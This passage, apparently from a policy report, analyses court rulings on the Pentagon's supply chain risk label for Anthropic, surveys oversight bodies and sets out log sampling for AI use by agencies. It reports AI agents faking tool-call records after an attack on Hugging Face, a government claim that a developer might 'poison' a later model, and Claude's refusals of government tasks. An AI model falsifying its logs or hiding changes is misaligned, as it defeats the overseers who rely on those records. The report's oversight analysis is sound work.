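Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on a traditional rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. Under this rule, a courthouse sign that bans "guns, knives and other items" does not ban sandwiches. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she would limit it to subversive or deceptive conduct. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being labeled a national security threat.

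The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress changed both "adversary" and "subvert" in 2018 when it could have copied the 2010 definition. But under the majority's reading, according to an analysis in the National Law Review, a software company could now count as a supply chain risk because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or because it can send out updates. Nearly every software supplier can do one or the other, so the statute would hardly limit whom an agency may exclude.

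The table sets the two rulings side by side.

| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier's motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did Hegseth properly reject milder measures? | No: nothing shows that he considered any | Yes: he could prefer a "clean break" to checking each system |
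| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No: it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No: notice and a chance to answer had to come first | Yes: a later chance to answer was enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Exclusion stands |

### The same facts, different conclusions

Both courts considered why the Pentagon had kept negotiating with a company it called a threat. The D.C. Circuit majority took the continued negotiations as evidence that the Pentagon was not retaliating. It reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the Pentagon had continued to seek a deal after the company published articles calling for limits.

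Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations. On 4 March, the day after the determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement, which an official who suspected sabotage would not normally write. She also relied on Hegseth's post, which attacked the company's "arrogance", and on Michael's memo, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for the higher risk. The email also fits a third explanation, that officials used the label to pressure Anthropic into accepting the clause they wanted. That would support the majority's view that the dispute was about a contract term, but it would not show that anyone feared sabotage.

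The courts also described Claude's refusals differently. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that the appeal record included cases where Claude refused government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

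The refusals that Lin discussed happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. PJ Media and RedState are partisan outlets, and neither reports how often Claude Gov refused requests or whether the refusals delayed any operation.

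The majority also cited a disagreement over a military operation abroad. According to RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. In the Californian case, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, while talking to a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. The record in that case does not show whether the executive was worried about reliability, law or morality. Judge Lin noted that Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop the use, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object.

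The evidence was much clearer on whether Anthropic could control Claude after delivery. Michael warned in his memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Two senior Anthropic employees replied in sworn declarations that an installed model does not change by itself and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The company also cannot see what the Pentagon asks the model. To change the model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it.

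Michael repeated his warning in a declaration of 17 March. His next declaration, a week later, left it out and discussed only the danger of future updates. The government offered no evidence against Anthropic's account. It then argued that the company might secretly "poison" a later version, and conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

Lin accepted that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage terms on Pentagon systems, while Katsas called the company "willing and able" to enforce contractual restrictions through training. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic could not change a copy of its model that the Pentagon was already running, but it could train the next version to refuse more requests. The Pentagon could reject that version after testing it, but would then have to keep the older model or switch suppliers.

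The judges differed most in how much they trusted the Pentagon's judgment. Lin accepted that she owed officials deference on national security, but she asked them for a specific reason to expect sabotage and found none. The D.C. Circuit majority considered it the secretary's job to weigh the risks of new technology.

The appeals court's approach was already visible on 8 April, when the same three judges refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that Katsas and Rao questioned at the May hearing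 whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all.

### What the courts could see, and when

Neither ruling shows how judges would handle a designation that rests on secret evidence. If the Pentagon uses its power under section 3252 to withhold its reasons, the supplier loses the usual court challenge, though Lawfare suggested that this bar might protect only the decision to withhold the reasons, not the designation itself. The courts did not have to settle that question because the government filed its entire record on Lin's public docket. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists no sealed or classified filing in the Washington case either.

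The public record was thin. Michael's memo contained the government's whole rationale. Officials wrote all but one of the supporting documents either on 2 or 3 March or for the lawsuit. The exception, a contractor's report of 26 February, gave no evidence of the alleged risks.

The Pentagon had also skipped checks inside the government. Its own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under section 3252. Michael wrote the assessment instead, although he was also negotiating the contract. He said a reorganisation had given his office this task, but Lin held that the rules still applied. The statute also requires the secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth's letters to the committees did not discuss this, so Congress could not check that part of his decision.

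Anthropic knew from 24 February that a designation was possible, but it did not know which technical claims officials would make. The notices of 4 March took effect at once. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company sued in both courts on 9 March but did not receive the determination itself until 19 March. It could ask the Pentagon to reconsider within 30 days. It received the Pentagon's decision by 4 June, more than two weeks after the D.C. Circuit heard oral argument.

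Section 4713 normally gives a supplier notice and a chance to respond before an agency acts, but the agency can shorten the procedure for an urgent national security interest. Hegseth declared such an interest. In April the judges listed what counts as urgent among the case's "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In September the majority accepted that the government needed to act quickly. This is hard to reconcile with the 180 days the Pentagon allowed for removing Claude. Officials may have had good reason to stop new installations immediately, but they could have done that and still given Anthropic a week to answer the memo.

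Judge Lin held that the Constitution required the Pentagon to give Anthropic a hearing before excluding it. She relied on a rule that the government must hear a company before both damaging the company's reputation and taking away a legal right, in this case the right to compete for government contracts. Unlike the judges in *Ralls*, the wind-farm case, she therefore did not need to find that the company had lost property. In her view, the Pentagon had misunderstood how Claude worked, and Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake.

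Lin cited the D.C. Circuit's own decision of 18 August in a case brought by the Chinese sensor maker Hesai. The court had held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company". Five weeks later, the majority in Anthropic's case excused the missing steps as harmless. The steps "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, according to a passage from Anthropic's rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This reasoning benefits officials who make up their minds early, because the more firmly they commit in public, the easier it is to argue that a hearing would have been pointless. Hegseth had announced on 27 February that his decision was final.

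Lin issued her first order, a temporary one, on 26 March, 27 days after the announcements. It blocked the wider bans and the designation under section 3252, but not the exclusion under section 4713. Her final ruling took six months. The D.C. Circuit issued its judgment 206 days after the determination, even though it had agreed to hear the case quickly. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude was about 1 September, more than three weeks before that judgment, so even a win for Anthropic would have come after the Pentagon was due to have finished removing the product.

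### Who should set the limits

The government argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier that can limit what a system does. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He believes the military faces uncertainty whenever the maker of a critical system keeps control over its lawful uses. A commander who has built a plan around Claude cannot stop halfway to argue about what counts as autonomous warfare. Testing reduces this worry but cannot remove it, because a model may react differently to an untested situation. Elected leaders also answer to the public for military decisions in a way that a company does not.

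This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could do so. But it does not explain why the Pentagon also needed a security label. The government answered that an ordinary contract termination would leave Claude inside products that other contractors supply. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem and that ordinary procurement rules can deal with subcontractors.

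Anthropic argues that the Pentagon presented a contract disagreement as a threat. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for years, and days before the designation Hegseth had considered using emergency powers to make the company keep supplying the Pentagon. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency was reportedly already using the model.

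On reliability, the government could fairly reply that a model may be useful for finding software flaws and still be unsuitable for weapons. But that doesn't explain why agencies would install new software from a company they suspected of planning sabotage.

The courts also disagreed about how much the label had harmed Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit majority noted that investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion after the exclusion, and thought that an ordinary termination for the same reasons would have been just as damaging. Lin gave little weight to the company's growth after March because her order had blocked most of the measures by then. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

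### What a witness could have settled

The negotiations ran for almost three months before the announcements, so there was time to check the facts. A technical expert with a clearance could have examined the installed model for any connection to Anthropic and compared its files with the version that the Pentagon had approved. These checks would have established, before Michael wrote his memo, whether Anthropic could control the model after delivery.

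The expert could also have collected every refusal from the agencies' logs, with the exact request and model version, and tried the same requests several times on Claude Gov. Some refusals would probably have come from the commercial model, as happened at the public health agency. The rest would have shown how often Claude Gov failed at lawful tasks, and whether retraining could fix it. This work would also have begun the system-by-system review that the Pentagon later considered too slow.

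A written note would have been enough to settle two of the disputed events. Michael's memo accused Anthropic of demanding an "approval role" in military operations. He later explained that this referred to a meeting on 4 December 2025, at which the company had said the Pentagon could call for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. A neutral note of that meeting would show whether Anthropic had wanted a say in ordinary operations or only in the exceptions. For the other event, someone could have asked the executive who questioned the operation what the concern was and written down the answer.

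The witness would need to be independent of both negotiators, because Michael had an interest in describing the company as dangerous and Amodei had an interest in describing it as harmless. The Pentagon's rules assign this task to an intelligence official, who would have been further from the negotiations than Michael but still a subordinate of Hegseth.

An independent witness would have left some questions open. Testing cannot prove that a future model will contain no hidden change, and a witness who records what officials say cannot be sure why they acted. Whether a company or a government should decide how the military uses AI is a political question. Judges decide what "manipulate" means, and under the majority's reading a good technical report might not have helped Anthropic much. The company openly trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas and Rao found that enough to bring it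 within the statute.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. It argues that the majority misread the statute, that Hegseth bypassed the required notice, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on fair procedure, and that the judges overlooked plain evidence of retaliation. Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) supports the first point, arguing that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

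The government opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That position is surprising, because the ruling could apply to almost any software supplier. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are few to base a forecast on. The court had not announced a decision on the request by 20 November.

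In the meantime, contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the other designation and the wider bans, but it does not require any agency to buy from Anthropic. The government had appealed her temporary order from March, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. A later update in the National Law Review reported no further action in California after the permanent injunction.

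If the full court adopts Henderson's reading, the Pentagon will have to show a risk that Anthropic would act deceptively. Evidence about what the company can do to an installed model, and what it might hide in a new one, would then matter under both statutes.

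## Continuing oversight by legislatures, inspectors and expert bodies

Anthropic could sue because it knew that the Pentagon had excluded it. When an agency misuses a model and the developer doesn't notice, or doesn't mind, nobody goes to court. Permanent oversight bodies can examine an agency's work without waiting for a complaint. They usually act too late to prevent the first mistake, but they can compare hundreds of operations, whereas a judge sees one application at a time.

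### What each body can demand

The National Security Act requires American intelligence agencies to keep the Senate and House intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant failures. The committees can hold closed hearings, issue subpoenas and recommend cutting an agency's budget. But testing a company's AI model may not count as an intelligence activity. If the NSA treats the tests as ordinary cyber security work, it could argue that it need not report them to these committees, so an AI law should name the committee that receives the reports.

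The president must also tell the committees about covert actions (secret operations meant to influence events abroad), normally before they begin. In extraordinary circumstances the president may limit this notice to the Gang of Eight, made up of the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on the two committees. The president must give written reasons for the limit, and after 180 days must either inform the other committee members or explain again why not.

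Presidents have used small briefings for other secrets. In July 2003 officials told Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, about the NSA's warrantless surveillance. He could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, and he kept a copy in a sealed envelope. The letter later proved that he had raised concerns, but the surveillance continued. A senator who is told that an agency has removed a model's refusals will need a technical adviser with a security clearance at the briefing.

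An inspector general is a watchdog inside a department who reports to both Congress and the department's head. Inspectors general can demand any of the department's records and subpoena documents from companies. The secretary of defence may stop an investigation to protect national security, but must give Congress the reasons.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board grew out of a recommendation by the 9/11 Commission. It has five members, at most three from one party, who serve six-year terms. In January 2014 it published a report concluding that the NSA's bulk collection of American phone records lacked a sound legal basis, and Congress ended the programme the next year. But the board's mandate covers action against terrorism, so an agency that copied a model to fight Chinese hackers could argue that the board had no authority to review it.

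Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can review any national security work in any federal department, so an agency can't escape review by moving a project to another department. NSIRA sends its findings to ministers and an annual report to the prime minister, who must put the report before Parliament. It is entitled to see everything except cabinet secrets, but in its early annual reports it complained that it could not search the signals agency's files independently.

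The Dutch CTIVD supervises the country's two intelligence services and can work directly in their systems. In 2024 it took over part of the checking of cyber operations, where it can order a service to stop. Its complaints department can also give binding orders. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the services to destroy five bulk datasets they had kept too long.

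Germany's Independent Control Council began work in 2022, after the Constitutional Court found the old supervision of foreign surveillance inadequate. Senior judges approve the foreign intelligence service's main surveillance measures, and a separate administrative unit checks how the service carries them out. The council reports at least every six months to a parliamentary panel that meets in secret.

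| Body | Appointment | Removal | Budget | Technical staff | Access to systems | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Party leaders or the chamber | Each chamber sets its own | Few | Depends on what agencies provide | Committee can vote to publish; if the president objects, the full chamber decides |
| US inspectors general | Mostly the president, with the Senate's consent | The president, after 30 days' notice and reasons to Congress | Congress, as a separate item | Auditors, some specialists | All department records | Unclassified reports |
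| US privacy board | The president, with the Senate's consent | Disputed in court | Congress | Few | Agency records within its mandate | Must publish what it safely can |
| Canada's NSIRA | The cabinet, after consulting party leaders | Only for cause | Parliament | In-house specialists | Everything except cabinet secrets | Annual report; edited versions of reviews |
| Dutch CTIVD | The government, from parliament's nominees | Only on grounds listed in the law | Parliament, within the prime minister's ministry | In-house specialists | Direct | Public reports with secret annexes |
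| German council | A parliamentary panel elects judges for 12 years | Protection like that of judges | Parliament, as a separate chapter | Administrative unit with technical experts | Systems that the foreign service alone controls | Mainly to the secret panel |

CTIVD does best on these criteria because it combines job protection with direct access and public reports. The German access rule is weaker when the service rents an AI model on a company's cloud. The service does not control that system alone, so the council may have to rely on what the service or the company hands over. The American committees have the most power, since Congress can change the law or cut off funding, but their members have many other duties and few technical staff.

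### The CIA and the Senate's files

In 2009 the Senate committee began to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read its documents at a CIA site in Virginia, on computers the agency supplied and maintained. The staff had their own section of the network, which CIA employees were not supposed to enter. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, told the Senate in March 2014 that in 2010 the CIA had cut off the staff's access to about 920 documents without telling them.

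Early in 2014 the CIA suspected that the investigators had obtained an internal review it had not meant to give them. In July the agency's own inspector general, David Buckley, reported that five CIA employees, two of them lawyers and three IT specialists, had improperly entered the investigators' files or caused others to do so. CIA security staff had also searched the investigators' emails. The agency had asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting the investigators, but Buckley found that the request was based on inaccurate information.

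The CIA's director, John Brennan, publicly denied Feinstein's charges in March but apologised to the committee's leaders after Buckley's finding. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, and a review board that Brennan had set up recommended no punishment for the five employees. The investigators still finished their work, and the committee published a summary of more than 500 pages in December 2014.

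Buckley's report is good evidence that an inspector inside an agency can act independently. The episode also shows the danger of doing oversight on the agency's computers. A reviewer who examines AI logs should copy them to machines that neither the agency nor the developer runs. Otherwise the people under review can see which sessions the reviewer has opened and prepare their explanations.

### The removals of 2025

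On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general in short emails, according to The Washington Times (2025). Congress had tried to prevent such dismissals with a 2022 law that required 30 days' notice to Congress and detailed reasons for each one. It passed the law after Trump removed two inspectors general in 2020 and said only that he had lost confidence in them.

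Eight of the 17 fired inspectors general sued, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, according to Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025). AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports her reason, which was that Trump could notify Congress and remove them again 30 days later. Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) adds that she did not regard 30 days out of office as irreparable harm. Her reasoning considers the harm to the inspectors, but Congress also lost a month's notice in which it could have asked what each inspector was investigating.

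In January 2025 Trump had also fired the privacy board's three Democrats. That left one active member, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*, and the board needs three for a quorum. Two of the three, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, a computer scientist, sued. In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton declared their removal void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

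The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended Walton's order on 1 July. Katsas and Rao, who later formed the majority against Anthropic, were on the panel. Bloomberg Law reported the judges' reasoning that Congress must limit the president's removal power explicitly, and that the law on the privacy board does not do so. The court then paused the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on a similar one.

That ruling, *Trump v. Slaughter*, came on 29 June 2026. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Congress may not stop the president from firing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will too. On the same day, however, the justices upheld job protection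 for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history.

The fired board members can still argue that *Slaughter* doesn't apply to them. The Supreme Court did not define executive power completely, but its examples were issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing private parties. The privacy board does none of these things, since its work is reading files and writing reports. The harder problem for the two men is that their statute has no provision on removal. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 their lawyer told the D.C. Circuit that Congress had signalled its intent to protect members from removal in another way, by moving the board out of the president's office and deleting a crucial clause from the law.

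LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, but a victory would come too late for Felten. Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) order that declared him still a member, he could serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest. A president who unlawfully fires a watchdog can therefore get most of what he wanted because the lawsuit takes so long.

If *Slaughter* also covers witnesses, Congress can't protect them from being fired, at least inside the executive branch. It could instead make firing them inconvenient. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on the procedures agencies must follow. One such rule could forbid an agency to copy a model's weights while the post of witness is vacant, so that firing the witness would stop the agency's access. By contrast, the agencies carried on when the privacy board lost its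 quorum, although the board could not. The government would probably call the rule a removal restriction in disguise, and no court has tested the idea. The law would also need a list of substitutes, so that an ordinary resignation did not block an urgent operation.

The witness could also be placed in the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the office's head may not carry out executive tasks because only Congress can remove him, so a witness from the office could watch and report but could not approve or veto. Congress would also have to widen the office's access, because the office cannot go to court for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

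### Two kinds of opacity

Deeks, whose work on companies as a check on secrecy is discussed above, extended her argument to AI in a 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*. National security work is already hidden from the public. AI adds a second layer of opacity because even the officials who run a system may not know why it gave a particular answer. If a senator asks why an agency put someone on a watch list, the agency may be able to explain very little, even if it answers honestly.

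The second layer is easier to deal with than it sounds. An inspector could give a model 500 old cases with known outcomes and count its mistakes, without understanding how it works. Supervisors can't see how an analyst thinks either, and they judge analysts by how often they are right. But the inspector needs access to the same version of the model that the agency uses, with the same tools, and a right only to see documents does not provide that.

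Congress has so far had trouble with the first layer. On 3 August 2026, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials about the secret testing framework under Executive Order 14409. The U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) asked nine questions and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

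Answers to several of the senators' questions would provide the kind of record a witness needs. The senators asked who decides that a model is dangerous, whether outside experts can take part in the benchmarking, and how a company can reply or appeal. They also asked how officials record the changes they ask a developer to make, including informal requests backed by the threat of an export control. This last question matters because a request made by phone leaves an inspector much less to read than an order does.

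The letter went to the White House and to the departments of State, the Treasury and Commerce, but not to the Pentagon or the NSA, whose director decides which models the framework covers. Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and one of the Gang of Eight. In March he had written to AI companies to ask which models they had supplied to the Pentagon and at what classification levels (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Neither he nor the other four could compel an answer, because the Republican majority controlled the committees.

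Later press coverage mentions no reply to the August letter. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that by 6 October two Democratic senators had also asked about the industry's influence on the framework. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July, according to a Politico report cited by Fortune (2026). The White House accepted their request to continue comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*.

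Consulting the companies is sensible because they know best what testing involves. But if officials could show a draft to three competing companies, they could hardly claim that no member of Congress with a clearance could read it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needs full access to the framework while it writes its own rules for frontier AI.

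### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's new term for AI, to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of its three vice chairs is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo against it, and Defense Secretary Hegseth is a member. According to the Hindustan Times, the force has 120 days to report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, on subjects that include civil liberties and standards for advanced models. If the period began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027.

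Speaking about companies whose AI agents break into other people's systems, Clayton has said that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" (MeriTalk, 2026). The force is considering whether developers should have to report such incidents. These aims are reasonable, but the force advises the president and supervises nobody, and several of its leaders run agencies that use or restrict AI. An agency that misused a model would face no scrutiny from the force unless those leaders chose to investigate their own staff.

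Michael has also said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate", according to an opinion piece from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato warns that there is no published threshold for such a decision. Companies can still go to court, although Cato says they cannot. Anthropic sued over its exclusion, and constitutional claims remain available against an export order.

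### What the new Congress may do

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will control its subpoena power from January. They have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, surveillance and the White House's ties with industry, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs reportedly oppose it because they would lose some of their jurisdiction.

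A new committee could hire engineers and follow one subject for years. But it would be of little use as a witness unless the chamber gave it the right to see intelligence files, a right the existing committees guard closely. It would be cheaper to set up a shared team of security-cleared technical staff that any relevant committee could call on.

Lawmakers have also formed a bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress, but a caucus is a voluntary group without subpoena power. In October, Maria Cantwell, who may return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed independent audits, continuous testing and incident reports. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes duties for developers under this plan, but none for the intelligence agencies that use their models. Apart from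 the planned inquiries into surveillance tools, most of the new majority's stated plans also focus on developers.

### OpenAI's offer to the overseers

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI offered the oversight bodies of democratic governments $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its services. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (OpenAI, 2026) argues that small teams using old methods can't review systems that work at machine speed. OpenAI plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the inputs and outputs of an AI-assisted decision and which other programs the model used. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, and OpenAI says that it should not itself oversee the government.

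Oversight bodies do need help, and OpenAI knows how its own records work. A body that refused all help from suppliers might understand the systems less well than the agency it reviews. But OpenAI also sells to the Pentagon, so it would be equipping the overseers of its own customer. Those overseers might conclude that an OpenAI filter had failed, or that an agency should buy from another company. The main danger is that a small office builds its methods around one company's tools and then can't afford to switch when the free credits run out. That is more likely than inspectors changing their findings because of the credits, which few would do.

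A model that misses a certain kind of error in its own work may also miss it when reviewing the log. OpenAI promises tools that work with other companies' models "where feasible", and the overseers should require that compatibility. Before relying on a tool, they could also plant 50 known violations in a test log and see how many it finds.

The legislature could accept the money into a common fund and let each oversight body choose its supplier. The tools should run on the body's own machines, because even the amount of use could reveal to a supplier that a large review had begun. Public money would be better still, because the bodies would not be indebted to a supplier, and five million dollars is a small sum for a government.

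### What a sample can find

Nobody can read every session in which an agency used a model, so an inspector might draw some at random. Suppose 2 per cent of the sessions in a large log break the rules. Each one the inspector draws then has a 98 per cent chance of being clean, and the chance that all of 100 sessions are clean is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. The inspector will therefore find at least one violation with a chance of about 87 per cent:

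1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

This works well for common violations. If only one session in 1,000 breaks the rules, the same sample has about a 10 per cent chance of including a violation, and the inspector would need to sample almost 3,000 sessions to raise that chance to 95 per cent. Even if a sample of 100 contains no violations, the true rate could be nearly 3 per cent. The most serious abuses may also be the rarest, and the inspector would almost certainly miss a single session in which an official searched for a political opponent.

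The calculation assumes that the inspector recognises every violation. If half of them look innocent, perhaps because the analyst typed a false purpose, the chance in the first example falls from 87 to 63 per cent.

Inspectors do better to look where violations are likely. Suppose a log of 100,000 sessions contains 20 violations, all among the 500 sessions in which someone had switched off a restriction. A random sample of 100 sessions from the whole log has a 2 per cent chance of including at least one violation, compared with about 99 per cent for a random sample of 100 from those 500. The inspector should still draw some sessions from the rest of the log, because analysts will otherwise soon learn which sessions nobody reads.

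Sampling a log can't reveal violations missing from it, and AI agents can falsify log entries. After the July attack on Hugging Face, outside researchers examined the records of the OpenAI agents involved and found successfully faked tool calls (false records of using other programs) in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. They described the faking as small in scale, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*.

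An inspector can expose some of these problems by comparing the log with the developer's records. If the model runs only on the agency's own machines, there may be no second record, and the inspector then depends on people who know what happened.

### Reports from inside

An analyst who sees a colleague search for a political opponent can report it to an inspector general. Getting the report to someone outside the agency is harder. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies found the complaint credible and urgent, and the law gave the acting director of national intelligence seven days to send it to Congress. The acting director held it back after the Justice Department advised that the law did not apply. Congress got the complaint weeks later, because the inspector general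 had told the committees that it existed. Trump fired the inspector general in April 2020, in one of the two removals that led to the 2022 law.

A report about misuse of a model should go to the oversight committees and the agency's head at the same time. The person reporting also needs protection. An American statute forbids retaliation against intelligence employees and contractors who report through approved channels. But the president, not a court, is responsible for enforcing it, which is a poor arrangement if the complaint concerns the president.

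The courts are still deciding how secure any federal employee's job is. In March 2026 the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears employees' appeals, accepted in a case about two immigration judges that nobody may restrict the president's power to remove officials. The full Federal Circuit agreed to review the case, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*. A judge in New York, Jesse Furman, rejected the government's argument in October (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). In July another appeals court required the CIA to allow appeals by officers it had dismissed over diversity assignments (Lyskawa, 2026, *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*). None of these rulings is about whistleblowers. But if the government wins, an agency could dismiss an employee who had reported misuse and give no reason, and the employee would have to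 prove that the dismissal was connected to the report.

Company staff have fewer people to whom they can report misuse. An engineer who runs a model for the NSA may see analysts using it beyond the approved purpose, but telling a journalist may be a crime, and the company may not want to upset its customer. California protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but state officials generally lack clearance to hear classified details. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups listed whistleblower protection among the measures that still deserve Congress's attention.

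A law on AI access should let agency and company staff report concerns to the same security-cleared contact outside both organisations, such as the witness or the staff of an oversight committee. It should forbid dismissing, suing or revoking the clearance of anyone who reports in good faith, and let a judge enforce that ban. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, but the contact can check them against the log before anyone interrupts an operation, so a false one will take up a few hours of an inspector's time.

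### A minimum public report

Because the public can't read the logs or the complaints, the oversight body should publish totals from them on a fixed date each year. It should do this rather than the agency, because an agency that writes its own report also chooses what to count, as the dispute over the FBI's compliance rate suggests.

| Figure | What to publish | How a bare total can mislead |
|---|---|---|
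| Counts | Approvals and sessions, separately for each kind of access | One approval may cover thousands of requests |
| Refusals | Requests that the approver refused or narrowed, and those the agency withdrew | An agency may withdraw a weak request before anyone refuses it |
| Errors | Violations, the number of sessions checked, and who found each violation | "No violations" may mean that nobody looked |
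| Delays | Time from each act until the witness learned of it; overdue reports; vacant oversight posts | An average can hide one case that took two years |

The oversight body should publish the number of sessions checked alongside the number of errors found. Finding no violations in a random sample of 100 sessions reveals little about a rare abuse, but finding none in a random sample of 10,000 would mean the true rate was probably below 0.03 per cent, provided the log was complete and the inspector could recognise a violation. If the agency persuades the oversight body that publishing one of these figures would help an adversary, the body should state in its report that a figure is missing and when it will reconsider publishing it.

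## The June 2026 export order worked through step by step

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Commerce lifted the order 18 days later. As far as the public record shows, no independent body approved the order or checked the evidence for it during that time. The dates are clear enough to work out what a witness requirement would have changed and when.

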